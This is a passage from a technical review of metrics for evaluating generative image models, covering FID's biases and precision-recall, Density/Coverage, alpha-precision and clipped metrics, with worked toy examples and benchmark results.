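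Vashist and colleagues also ran tests that did reduce variety, again using real photographs, with 50,000 images each time. FID rose from 0.76 with all 1,000 classes to 7.80 with 500 classes and 35.46 with 100. In another test, they kept every class but had 100 of them make up half of the images, and FID was 7.72. Both changes raised FID, but a reader who saw only a score near 7.8 could not tell whether a model had dropped half of its classes, produced them all in distorted proportions, or made poor images.

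### The bias of each distance as an objective

A symmetric distance can still favour seeking or covering when the model cannot fit the data. When Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture, minimizing MMD or the Jensen–Shannon divergence placed it on one mode. Bischoff and colleagues repeated the exercise with three distances. Minimizing sliced Wasserstein spread the Gaussian over both modes and the region between them, while minimizing MMD or a classifier objective placed it on the larger mode. The classifier objective used the cross-entropy of the best possible classifier, which amounts to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so this result agrees with Li and Farnia's theorem. When the model was a mixture of two Gaussians, minimizing any of the three distances gave the correct fit.

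For the Fréchet distance the bias follows from the formula. As with forward KL, the best single Gaussian is the one that matches the mean and covariance of the data. For kernel distances it depends on the bandwidth. Suppose that three quarters of the data come from N(−3, 1) and one quarter from N(3, 1):

| | Wide fit, N(−1.5, 7.75) | One-peak fit, N(−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0 | 5.43 |
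| MMD², Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.123 | 0.072 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 10 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |

MMD favours the fit to the larger peak when its kernel is narrow, and the wide fit when its kernel is wider than the gap between the peaks. Whether it is mode-seeking therefore depends on the kernel and the data.

These biases matter more now that developers train on FID. A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, far more than a training step can process. Yang and colleagues keep running averages of the mean and covariance over many steps and adjust the network using only the current batch of 1,024 images. The FID of their best one-step generator fell from 2.29 to 0.72.

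FID does not show whether a model is too narrow or too wide, but its gradient does. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) turns FID into a reward for each image, equal to how much adding that image would lower the score. With one feature, equal means and a sample at distance u from the mean, the reward is (1 − σ_p/σ_q)(σ_q² − u²). For the narrow model above it is u² − 0.25, which favours unusual images, and for the wide model it is 0.75 − u²/3, which favours typical ones. Training on FID can therefore correct either error in the overall spread, but not differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged.

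After such training, a low FID mostly shows that the optimizer worked. People who compared images from Yang and colleagues' best generator with real photographs preferred the photographs more often, although the generator's FID was well below that of the photographs. The improvement also transferred poorly to other embeddings. Yang and colleagues divided each generator's Fréchet distance by that of the validation images, so that real images score 1. Training a smaller generator on Inception features alone lowered this ratio from 1.98 to 0.48 in Inception's embedding, but only from 23.3 to 21.1 in CLIP's. Training on three embeddings at once, none of them CLIP, lowered the CLIP ratio to 9.8.

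A fair comparison therefore needs an embedding that played no part in building the model. The sampling method in *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* had the lowest FD-DINOv2 in all nine tests, but one of the three generators, SeFi-Image, works in a space built on DINOv2 features. For that generator the paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure, and two rival methods had a lower CMMD on one of the test sets.

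## Precision and recall for generative models

The dropping model and the overspread model get almost the same overall scores. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi et al., 2018) proposed replacing the single score with two. Precision is the share of the model's output that the data could have produced, and recall is the share of the data that the model could have produced. A mode-seeking model should have high precision and low recall, and a mode-covering model the reverse.

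They tested the idea on photographs from CIFAR-10. The reference set contained five of the ten classes. In place of a model's output, they used real images from the first class, then the first two, and so on up to all ten. The sets with four and six classes had similar FIDs. In principle, the four-class set has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, and the six-class set has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1. The measured values also showed higher precision and lower recall for the four-class set.

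### From two numbers to a curve

One precision value and one recall value are enough if the model gets the proportions right wherever it overlaps with the data. The dropping model produces A, B and C in the correct ratio, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.9. The overspread model has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1.

The sharpened model is harder to score, because its excess of As looks like a loss of precision and its shortage of Cs and Ds looks like a loss of recall. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore allow a whole range of answers. In their definition, q has precision α at recall β if some distribution μ satisfies both of these equations:

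p = β · μ + (1 − β) · ν_p

q = α · μ + (1 − α) · ν_q

Here μ is a part that the data and the model share, ν_p is what the model misses, and ν_q is what the model adds. Taking μ = q gives the sharpened model a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, because the data contain three quarters as much A as the model makes. Taking μ = p gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.33, because the model makes D a third as often as it appears in the data.

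The best achievable pairs form the precision-recall curve. Sajjadi and colleagues prove that a simple formula gives every point on it, with λ, the ratio of precision to recall, running over all positive numbers:

precision(λ) = Σ min(λ·p, q)

recall(λ) = precision(λ)/λ = Σ min(p, q/λ)

The table gives precision and then recall for the three models.

| λ | Dropping model | Sharpened model | Overspread model |
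|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.33, 1 | 0.33, 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.63, 0.95 | 0.67, 1 |
| 1 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.867, 0.867 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| 4/3 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.675 |

At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance between p and q. This value gives the same information as the best classifier's accuracy in the previous section, so it cannot distinguish the dropping model from the overspread one, but the rest of the curve can. The dropping model's curve is a rectangle with its corner at precision 1 and recall 0.9, and the overspread model's is a rectangle with its corner at precision 0.9 and recall 1. The sharpened model's curve bends gradually from one axis to the other, which happens whenever two distributions contain the same items in different proportions.

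The highest precision on the curve is the share of the model's samples that fall in the support of the data. The highest recall is the share of the data that falls in the support of the model. Most later metrics estimate only these two values, called support-based precision and recall. Both are 1 for the sharpened model, as they would be for a perfect model. Support-based recall therefore detects dropped modes but not sharpening.

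### Summarising the curve

A full curve is awkward to report, so Sajjadi and colleagues reduce it to two numbers with a weighted average:

F_b = (1 + b²) · precision · recall / (b² · precision + recall)

Two scores summarize the curve. F_8, the highest value of F_b along the curve with b = 8, mostly reflects recall, and F_1/8, the highest value with b = 1/8, mostly reflects precision. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, a reformulation from November 2025, defines b the other way round, so its F_8 is a precision score. It also discusses the area under the curve and a median point, where the straight line from the origin that cuts this area in half meets the curve.

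| | Dropping model | Sharpened model | Overspread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-based precision, recall | 1, 0.90 | 1, 1 | 0.90, 1 |
| F_1/8, F_8 (Sajjadi and colleagues) | 0.998, 0.901 | 0.995, 0.970 | 0.901, 0.998 |
| Median point: precision, recall | 1, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.90, 1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The area under the curve is the same for the two mirror-image curves, so it hides the difference that the curve was meant to show. The F-scores separate dropping from overspread but barely react to sharpening. Only the median point distinguishes all three models from a perfect one and from each other. However, it lowers the sharpened model's precision as well as its recall, even though every item that model makes is realistic. Precision on the curve is therefore stricter than fidelity, because it also counts realistic items as errors when the model makes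 them too often.

### Estimating the curve from samples

Applying the formula to images requires estimates of p and q. Sajjadi and colleagues embed the real and generated images with the Inception network, pool them, and use k-means to form 20 clusters, which replace the five cells. They estimate p as the fraction of all real images that fall in each cluster, and q as the same fraction for generated images. Because k-means starts from random centres, they repeat the procedure and average the curves.

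In one test, two GANs trained on handwritten digits both had an FID of 49. One made clear images of only some digits, and the other made poor images of all ten. Their precision-recall curves crossed at a recall of about 0.6. The first GAN had higher precision below that point, and the second had higher precision above it. The method can also detect a loss of variety within a single digit. Two other GANs had collapsed to drawing only the digit 1, and the one that also drew tilted 1s had slightly higher recall.

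However, clusters can be too coarse. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) compared two sets of photographs, each with 80 ImageNet classes, and varied how many classes the sets shared. With only twenty clusters, images from different classes fell into the same cluster, so the two sets looked much more alike than they were. In another test, 60 percent of the real faces were women and all the "generated" ones were. The true precision-recall curve has a sharp corner at a recall of 0.6, but clustering smoothed it away, whatever the number of clusters.

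Simon and colleagues replaced the clusters with a classifier that labels each item as real or generated. They prove that

precision(λ) = λ · (share of real items labelled generated) + (share of generated items labelled real)

when the classifier labels an item real if λ·p ≥ q and generated otherwise. Take the sharpened model at λ = 1. This classifier labels A as generated, since the model makes A too often, and labels B, C and D as real. It is wrong about 0.4 of the real items, namely the As, and about 0.467 of the generated ones, which gives 0.867 as before. Changing λ changes the cost of one kind of mistake relative to the other. That is how the curve recovers the direction of the error, which overall accuracy loses.

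Any classifier other than the optimal one gives a value that is too high. Simon and colleagues therefore train one classifier with a continuous output on part of the data and measure its two error rates on the rest at every possible threshold. For each λ, they keep the smallest value that these error rates give. Apart from sampling noise, the estimated curve lies above the true one, so a weak classifier makes a model look better than it is. On raw pixels, a very strong classifier could use small artifacts to separate real and generated images perfectly, and the curve would shrink to the origin. Embedding the images first removes many of these artifacts.

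The November 2025 reformulation needs no training. To classify an item, it finds the item's k nearest neighbours in the pooled real and generated samples, multiplies the number of real neighbours by a factor γ, and labels the item real if the result is at least the number of generated neighbours. Sweeping γ replaces sweeping the threshold. Half the samples serve as neighbours and the other half are used to measure the errors, and k grows with the square root of the sample size. The paper proves that, on average, the estimate approaches the true curve as the number of samples grows.

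A variant counts neighbours within a fixed radius instead. Its bias has an upper bound that shrinks like N^(−1/(2+d)) for N samples in d dimensions. In 64 dimensions, halving this bound would take 2^66 times as many samples, though the actual bias may be far smaller.

The paper tested the estimates on mixtures of Gaussians in 64 dimensions, where the true curve is known. The data put weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0 on four clusters, and the model put 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on them, so it missed one cluster, added another and gave the wrong weights to the other two. With each cluster as a cell, the highest precision is 0.6 and the highest recall is 0.8, but at λ = 1 both are 0.3. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the nearest-neighbour curve was very close to the true one.

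### Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, went back to the two support-based numbers and estimated the supports directly. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Embed equal numbers of real and generated images with a pretrained network. They used 50,000 of each and VGG-16, an image classifier.
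2. Around each real image, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images. They chose k = 3. Together the balls approximate the support of the data.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls.
4. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of them.

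Write x_1 to x_N for the real embeddings and y_1 to y_M for the generated ones. Let B(x) be the ball around x, whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

precision = (1/M) Σ_j 1[y_j lies in B(x_i) for at least one i]

recall = (1/N) Σ_i 1[x_i lies in B(y_j) for at least one j]

The balls are small where real images are plentiful and larger where real images are rare, which fills the gaps between them. A larger k raises both precision and recall.

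Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four versions of StyleGAN trained on faces, which differed in truncation and training time. One version made good faces with moderate variety, and another made varied faces that were nearly all broken. Their FIDs were almost equal, but their precision differed clearly. BigGAN's images of lemons and broccoli had good FID despite very low recall. These classes vary little, so missing much of their variety adds little to FID.

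Recall still measures only the extent of the distribution, as a truncation experiment on real images confirmed. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced a random subset of StyleGAN's internal codes with the average code. The model could still produce every face it could before, but it produced one typical face far too often, which is a strong form of sharpening. Precision rose. Recall also rose slightly, because the remaining samples were further apart and their balls grew. FID did detect the change.

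Researchers disagree about what precision should be when a model collapses completely. As the truncation value ψ goes to 0, StyleGAN's output shrinks to a single good face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues expect a precision of 1 because that face looks real, and they consider the low precision reported by the clustering method a fault. *A New Perspective* gives the correct value as 0, because a single point has zero probability under a continuous distribution of faces, so the two distributions share no probability mass. The two values follow from different definitions of precision. The first definition is more useful for judging how realistic the samples look, but a high precision under it doesn't show whether the model has collapsed.

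The strict definition of support can also make scores misleadingly high. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so two Gaussians have the same support however far apart they are, and their exact precision and recall are always 1. *A New Perspective* gives an example in which the data is white noise and the model always produces the same photograph of a dog with a trace of Gaussian noise. The exact precision is 1, although the dog looks nothing like a typical sample of the data. The nearest-neighbour metrics avoid this problem only because a finite sample contains almost nothing from the far tails.

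### Density and Coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, kept the balls but used them differently. In place of precision they proposed Density, which counts how many real balls contain each generated image. In place of recall they proposed Coverage, the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image:

Density = (1/(k·M)) Σ_j Σ_i 1[y_j lies in B(x_i)]

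Coverage = (1/N) Σ_i 1[at least one y_j lies in B(x_i)]

Density and Coverage use balls around real images only, whereas recall uses balls around generated images. Generative models often produce stray images far from all others, and the balls around these are huge, so recall can count a real image as covered even if it resembles nothing the model makes. When Naeem and colleagues added stray StyleGAN images to a generated set, recall rose by more than 11 percent for faces and 15 percent for bedrooms, while Coverage rose by less than 2 percent.

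We can also use these definitions to calculate a perfect model's expected scores. Its expected Density is exactly 1. For Coverage, a real image's ball contains no generated image exactly when the image's k nearest neighbours, among all the real and generated images, are all real. If the model is perfect and the two sets are large and equal in size, each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so the chance that all k are real is 1/2^k. The expected Coverage is therefore 1 − 1/2^k. Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5, which gives 0.969.

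Precision and recall have no such formula, and their values for a perfect model depend on the data. For two samples of 10,000 points from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, Naeem and colleagues measured a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, compared with a Density of 1.06 and a Coverage of 0.97. *A New Perspective* reports a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74 for two sets of 40,000 landscape images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated with identical settings.

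Coverage also reacts to sharpening. Naeem and colleagues took data with ten clusters and gradually moved the generated samples into one of them, thinning out the other nine together. Recall did not fall until that cluster held 90 percent of the samples, while Coverage fell steadily. Recall stays high because when the model makes few samples in a cluster, they lie far apart, so the balls around them are large and still contain the real images there. Coverage falls because the balls around the real images keep their size, and more and more of them contain no generated samples.

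The same argument gives Coverage for the five cells. Suppose the cells lie far apart, the samples inside each cell resemble the data, and the real and generated sets are large and equal in size. In a cell where the model produces q/p times the correct amount, a neighbour is real with probability 1/(1 + q/p), so a real item is uncovered with probability 1/(1 + q/p)^k.

| | Perfect model | Dropping model | Sharpened model | Overspread model |
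|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Density | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Expected Coverage, k = 5 | 0.969 | 0.879 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The sharpened model leaves 24 percent of the real items in D uncovered, compared with 3 percent for a perfect model. But D is only a tenth of the data, so total coverage falls by 0.023. Coverage would detect strong sharpening, as it did with the ten clusters, but moderate sharpening is easy to miss among other small differences.

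The pairs of metrics can also disagree on images. *A New Perspective* used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make 40,000 images for the prompt "butterfly", which served as the data, and 40,000 for "blue butterfly". The second set should have low recall because it lacks the other colours. Nearest-neighbour recall was 0.21, with a precision of 0.65. Coverage was 0.42, and the corresponding precision, which swaps the roles of the two sets, was 0.14. Precision might be low as well, because the blue butterflies in the first set mostly have white backgrounds, while those in the second have more varied ones. The true precision and recall are unknown, so there is no way to tell which pair is closer to them.

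### Seven points by hand

A small example on a line shows how the four formulas work. The real points are 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the generated points are 0.5, 1.5 and 6. With k = 1, the ball around each real point reaches the nearest other real point.

| Real point | Radius | Ball | Generated points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.5 |
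| 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 | 6 |

Every generated point lies in at least one ball, so precision is 3/3 = 1. Every ball contains a generated point, so Coverage is 4/4 = 1. The last column has five entries, so Density is 5/(1 · 3) = 1.67.

For recall, we draw the balls around the generated points. The ball around 0.5 has radius 1 and contains the real points 0 and 1. The ball around 1.5 also has radius 1 and contains 1 and 2. The ball around 6 has radius 4.5 and reaches from 1.5 to 10.5, so it contains 2 and 10. The balls cover all four real points, so recall is 1.

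No metric detects a fault, although the generated point 6 lies in the middle of a gap, four units from the nearest real point. The ball around the isolated real point at 10 covers it, because that ball has to extend 8 units to reach a neighbour. Without that real point, the generated point would lie outside every real ball and precision would fall to 0.67.

Density would still be 4/3, because the two good points each lie in two balls and make up for the bad one. A Density above 1 can therefore hide poor samples, so Salvy and colleagues cap each sample's contribution. Even a perfect score means little with so few points. A Coverage of 1 is luck here, since Naeem and colleagues' finite-sample formula gives a perfect model an expected Coverage of only 0.5 with these numbers of points.

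### Typical regions and graded membership

Two other pairs of metrics replace all-or-nothing membership in a support. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) introduced one pair, α-precision and β-recall, which shrink the support to its most typical part. The α-support of the real data is the smallest region that contains a fraction α of the data, so it consists of the densest places. α-precision, P_α, is the share of generated samples inside this region. β-recall, R_β, is the share of real samples inside the smallest region that contains a fraction β of the generated samples.

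For a perfect model, P_α = α and R_β = β at every level, and Alaa and colleagues prove that only a perfect model achieves this. At α = β = 1 the two metrics reduce to support-based precision and recall. In practice, Alaa and colleagues train a network that maps the data into a ball with the typical items near the centre, so each α-support is a smaller ball inside it.

Suppose the five cells have equal volume, so that A is the densest part of the data. The 0.4-support is then cell A, which holds 53 percent of the sharpened model's samples. P_0.4 is therefore 0.53 rather than the ideal 0.4, which reveals sharpening that support-based precision misses. P_0.4 is also above the ideal for the dropping model, at 0.44, but below it for the overspread model, at 0.36.

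To get single numbers, Alaa and colleagues integrate the distance from the ideal line:

integrated α-precision = 1 − 2 ∫ |P_α − α| dα

They treat β-recall in the same way. Here the integrated precision and recall are 0.90 and 0.90 for the dropping model, 0.82 and 0.82 for the sharpened model, and 0.90 and 0.92 for the overspread model. Because the absolute value discards the direction of the error, these scores barely separate the dropping model from the overspread one, although the curves separate them clearly. The integrated scores are better at measuring how far a model is from the data than at showing whether it seeks or covers modes.

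The probabilistic precision and recall of Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, keep the balls but change them in two ways. All balls in a set have the same radius R, equal to 1.2 times the average distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. And membership fades with distance, from 1 at the centre of a ball to 0 at its edge. A generated point y at distance d_i from the real point x_i gets the score

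1 − Π_i (1 − max(0, 1 − d_i/R))

The score of a point y is the probability that y belongs to at least one ball, if the memberships are independent. Precision is the average score of the generated points, and recall is the same calculation with the real and generated sets exchanged.

In the seven-point example with k = 1, the nearest-neighbour distances of the real points are 1, 1, 1 and 8, which average 2.75, so R = 3.3. The points 0.5 and 1.5 each score 0.99. The point 6 is 4 units from the nearest real point, so it scores 0, and precision is 0.66. For recall, the generated points give R = 2.6. The real points 0, 1 and 2 score 0.89, 0.96 and 0.89, the point 10 scores 0, and recall is 0.69. Because all the balls share one radius, the one around the isolated point at 10 does not stretch across the gap, although that point still raises the average nearest-neighbour distance from 1 to 2.75.

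## Where precision and recall fail, and the proposed repairs

Most of the researchers who proposed these metrics justified them with a few tests that older metrics failed. This left open whether each new metric would pass everyone else's tests. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) collected the tests in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* and ran six pairs of metrics through all of them. Four of the pairs come from the previous section: nearest-neighbour precision and recall, Density and Coverage, integrated α-precision and β-recall, and probabilistic precision and recall. The other two also use nearest-neighbour balls:

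- Recall cover, by Cheema and Urner, counts a real item as covered only if its ball contains several generated samples. With 1,000 items in each set, the ball reaches the 13th nearest real neighbour and has to contain at least 5 generated samples. Precision cover swaps the two sets.
- Symmetric recall, by Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, is the smaller of recall and Coverage. Symmetric precision is the smaller of precision and the share of generated samples whose own balls contain a real item.

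Räisä and colleagues left out precision-recall curves because they wanted metrics that give a single number.

### Fifteen tests with known answers

Each test compares artificial "real" and "generated" data for which the correct result is clear in advance. Some tests shift or stretch one Gaussian relative to another. Others add or remove clusters, change the number of samples, place the data on spheres, or imitate tables of numbers. Most tests use 1,000 items per set and average over 10 repeats. A metric passes a test that runs in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions only if it passes in all three.

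A program decides whether a metric passes, mainly by two kinds of criteria. One concerns the shape of the curve. For example, a score that should fall has to end at least 0.2 below where it started. The other concerns exact values, such as a score within 0.05 of 1 when the two distributions are identical. Together with criteria for sample size and changes of unit, this gives 30 verdicts per metric. Adding up the published verdicts gives these totals:

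| Metric pair | Fidelity metric, passes out of 30 | Coverage metric, passes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and Coverage | 18 | 13 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |

The totals give only a rough ranking. When Salvy and colleagues reran the code, seven verdicts changed, because the benchmark uses different random seeds in each session.

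Most metrics got the shape right more often than the exact values. Probabilistic recall had the right shape in 7 of 14 cases, more than any other coverage metric, but the right values in only 2 of 13. In some tests in 64 dimensions, the best possible integrated α-precision was about 0.5, a score that would indicate poor data in fewer dimensions. Density reached about 200 in some tests, although it is about 1 for identical distributions.

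### Removing modes one at a time or all at once

Two of the tests are directly relevant to mode-seeking. In both, the real data consist of ten equally common Gaussian clusters. In the first test, the generated data lose nine of the clusters one after another. In the second, the shares of all nine shrink together until they reach zero, so every step before the last is a case of sharpening. The table shows which coverage metrics produced curves of the right shape.

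| Metric | Clusters removed one at a time | Nine clusters shrinking together |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | pass | fail |
| Coverage | pass | pass |
| Integrated β-recall | fail | fail |
| Recall cover | fail | pass |
| Symmetric recall | pass | fail |
| Probabilistic recall | pass | pass |

Recall fails the shrinking test because, as Naeem and colleagues had found, its balls grow around the few samples left in a thinned-out cluster. The coverage and recall cover metrics avoid this because their balls surround real items, and probabilistic recall avoids it because its balls all have the same radius.

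To pass, however, a metric needs to have fallen by only 0.1 when the shrinking is 95 percent complete and each of the nine clusters has about a twentieth of its proper share. The sharpened model in the five-cell example still makes D a third as often as it should, and its expected Coverage was only 0.023 below a perfect model's. Passing this test therefore does not show that a metric would detect moderate sharpening.

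Fidelity metrics should stay constant in both tests, because every generated sample is realistic. Precision and probabilistic precision did, but symmetric precision, precision cover and integrated α-precision failed both tests. Symmetric precision falls because the balls around crowded samples shrink until they contain no real items. On photographs from CIFAR-10, Salvy and colleagues also found that symmetric precision and precision cover fell as they moved samples from nine classes into the tenth. With these two metrics, a mode-seeking model can appear to make poor images.

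The benchmark also has a test named "mode collapse", but it tests overspread, which is close to the opposite. The real data have two clusters, and the model is a single wide Gaussian that covers both clusters and the gap between them. All six fidelity metrics fell as the gap widened, as they should, but all six coverage metrics failed the test.

### Outliers

Isolated real items have large balls, like the point 10 in the seven-point example, and Salvy and colleagues found a severe case in real images. Among 13 models trained on CIFAR-10, a normalizing flow had the highest Density, 2.47. But 48,373 of the 50,000 real balls contained none of its images, while four contained more than 10,000 each. The real photographs at the centres of those four were unusual: a nearly grey picture of a ship, a cat against a background of its own colour, a horse that seems to have two legs, and a toy ship on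 a stand. When the researchers limited the radius of the balls, the flow's Density fell to 0.00.

In the benchmark, a single outlier was enough to make precision, recall and symmetric precision fail a test that they otherwise passed.

### The choice of k and the number of samples

Vashist and colleagues compared 10,000 images from a one-step generator with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and changed only k. The last row of the table adds the expected Coverage of a perfect model, 1 − 1/2^k.

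| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Coverage | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coverage of a perfect model | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same images can have a recall of 0.44 or 0.98 depending on k, so a recall value means little without k. Comparing it with the recall of real photographs at the same k is more useful. At k = 1, 10,000 other real photographs had a recall of 0.52, which is 0.08 higher than the generator's. Coverage matched its ideal value at every k, so it detected no fault in this generator.

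The number of samples also matters, especially when the two sets differ in size. Vashist and colleagues compared 10,000 reference photographs with a "generated" set that also consisted of real photographs. When they increased the generated set from 10,000 to 50,000, symmetric precision fell from 0.50 to 0.17, because the photographs in the larger set were closer together and the balls around them shrank until few contained a reference image.

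Duplicates make recall fail more abruptly. In another test, Vashist and colleagues kept the set at 50,000 photographs but made more and more of them exact copies. With k = 3, recall fell from 0.713 with no copies to 0.492 with 20,000 distinct photographs, and then to exactly 0 with 10,000. Each photograph then appeared five times, so its third nearest neighbour was a copy and its ball had radius zero. A model that produces many exact duplicates can therefore have a recall far below the share of the data that it covers.

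Räisä and colleagues tested the effect of sample size with two cubes of side 1 that share a fifth of their volume, so precision and recall should both be 0.2. No metric came close to 0.2 for every number of dimensions, and many were still changing at 10,000 samples. In 64 dimensions, a metric based on distances can barely distinguish the cubes, because shifting one by only 0.025 along each axis reduces the overlap to a fifth (0.975^64 is about 0.2). The total shift is then 0.2, while two random points in the same cube are about 3.3 apart.

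### Opposite errors in high dimensions

In 2023 Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed found that precision and recall become lopsided in high dimensions. Räisä and colleagues repeated their test, which spreads the real data evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and the generated data over a sphere of radius r with the same centre. Unless r = 1, the spheres share no points, so every metric should be low.

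The failure follows from Pythagoras's theorem. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so two real points are about √2 apart, and a real and a generated point are about √(1 + r²) apart. A real ball has a radius close to √2, so it contains generated points when r is below 1 and none when r is well above 1. Generated balls have a radius of about √2 · r, so they contain real points only when r is above 1. Precision and recall are then roughly:

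| | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sphere, r well below 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Larger sphere, r well above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Judged by precision and recall, a model on the smaller sphere would look mode-seeking and one on the larger sphere mode-covering, although neither produces any point of the data. Recall and Coverage also give opposite results. Symmetric recall is the smaller of the two, which is 0 in both rows, and symmetric precision does the same for fidelity.

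This correction conflicts with another test in the benchmark, which varies the spread of a Gaussian in 64 dimensions. The samples again lie close to spheres, with the real ones about 8 from the centre and those of the narrowest model about 2.5. To pass, a fidelity metric must give the inner samples a high score in this test, because the narrow Gaussian lies within the wide one, but a low score in the sphere test, even though the samples look almost the same in both. Precision, Density and probabilistic precision passed the Gaussian test, integrated α-precision and symmetric precision passed the sphere test, and no fidelity metric passed both.

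High dimensions can also hide a large difference. In another test, the two distributions are about six standard deviations apart in one dimension and identical in up to 1,000 others. With 1,000 identical dimensions, the gap increases the typical distance between a real and a generated point by less than 1 percent. Every metric failed this test. Räisä and colleagues suggest that future metrics will have to use something other than straight-line distances.

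### Advice and objections

Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of these metrics to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms. For comparing models, they recommend checking how the result changes with the size of the dataset and choosing metrics by the failures that matter:

- To detect dropped, merged or invented modes, they prefer precision, probabilistic precision and probabilistic recall.
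- If outliers are likely, they avoid precision, symmetric precision and recall.
- To tell apart distributions on nearby surfaces, they prefer symmetric precision, symmetric recall and integrated α-precision.

If several metrics remain, they suggest computing all of them and seeing whether they agree.

They also answer three objections. The first is that the tests are too simple to represent real data. They reply that a metric that fails simple cases is unlikely to work on complex ones. The right answer is also clear for simple data, which is rarely true of photographs. The second objection is that some tests may be irrelevant or badly designed. They reply that many tests would have to be removed before any metric passed nearly all the rest. The third objection is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. They agree, but argue that its users need to know where it fails.

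The second reply is right about the overall conclusion but weaker for individual verdicts. The Gaussian and sphere tests pull fidelity metrics in opposite directions, so a metric will almost certainly fail at least one. Salvy and colleagues point out another problem in a test that adds invented modes while keeping the number of samples fixed, which leaves fewer samples for each real mode. A metric that measures how well the model reproduces the data's proportions should then drop, but the benchmark counts the drop as a failure.

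### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

The metrics of Salvy and colleagues start from Density and Coverage and limit how much any one item can contribute. For Clipped Density, a real ball's radius can be no larger than the median radius. Each generated sample y then gets a score of at most 1:

c(y) = min(1, (number of real balls containing y)/k)

Clipped Density = min(1, (average c of generated samples)/(average c of real items))

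For the real items, the count excludes each item's own ball. In the seven-point example with k = 1, the median radius is 1, so the ball around the real point 10 no longer contains the generated point 6. The generated points 0.5, 1.5 and 6 score 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. The real points score 1, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.75. Clipped Density is the ratio of these averages, 0.89, compared with 1 for precision and 1.67 for Density.

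For Clipped Coverage, each real item x gets a score that depends on how many generated samples its ball contains:

u(x) = min(1, (number of generated samples in the ball around x)/k)

Clipped Coverage = g(average u of real items)

The radii are not limited here. The function g corrects for chance. Even for a perfect model, many balls contain fewer than k generated samples by chance, so with k = 5 and large sets the average of u is only 0.754. Salvy and colleagues derive this average for any share of good samples and choose g so that the score equals that share. For example, a mixture of 90 percent real images and 10 percent noise scores 0.9. A score of 0.4 thus means that the set is as good as one with 40 percent real images, though slight faults in every image could also give that score.

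Clipped Coverage does respond to sharpening. In the five-cell example, with the same assumptions as for Coverage, the average of u is 0.717 for the sharpened model, which g converts to 0.91. This fall of 0.09 is about four times the fall in Coverage. With 50,000 images, the standard deviation of the score was below 0.01, so a fall of this size would be easy to detect. But the dropping and overspread models score nearly the same as the sharpened one, at 0.90. Clipped Density is 0.90 for the overspread model and 1 for the other two. Together, the two metrics therefore separate overspread from mode-seeking but hardly separate dropping from sharpening. The scores of individual real items would separate those two, since items in D average 0 under the dropping model and 0.33 under the sharpened one.

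Capping Clipped Density at 1 also discards a useful sign of mode-seeking. Strong guidance raised one diffusion model's uncapped value to about 1.6 because its samples avoided the sparse parts of the data. Salvy and colleagues cap the score so that the best value means matching the real data, not exceeding it.

Clipped Density passes on 19 of the benchmark's 30 verdicts. Clipped Coverage passes on 14, or 18 if one accepts the objections of Salvy and colleagues to four of its failures. Two of those four were near misses, including a score of 0.947 where the criterion required at least 0.95. Both metrics still fail the tests with spheres, cubes and one differing dimension.

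### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues (2026) drop the balls and average the distances themselves, a method that researchers in 3D vision use to compare sets of points:

Chamfer-Fidelity = average distance from a generated sample to its K nearest real items

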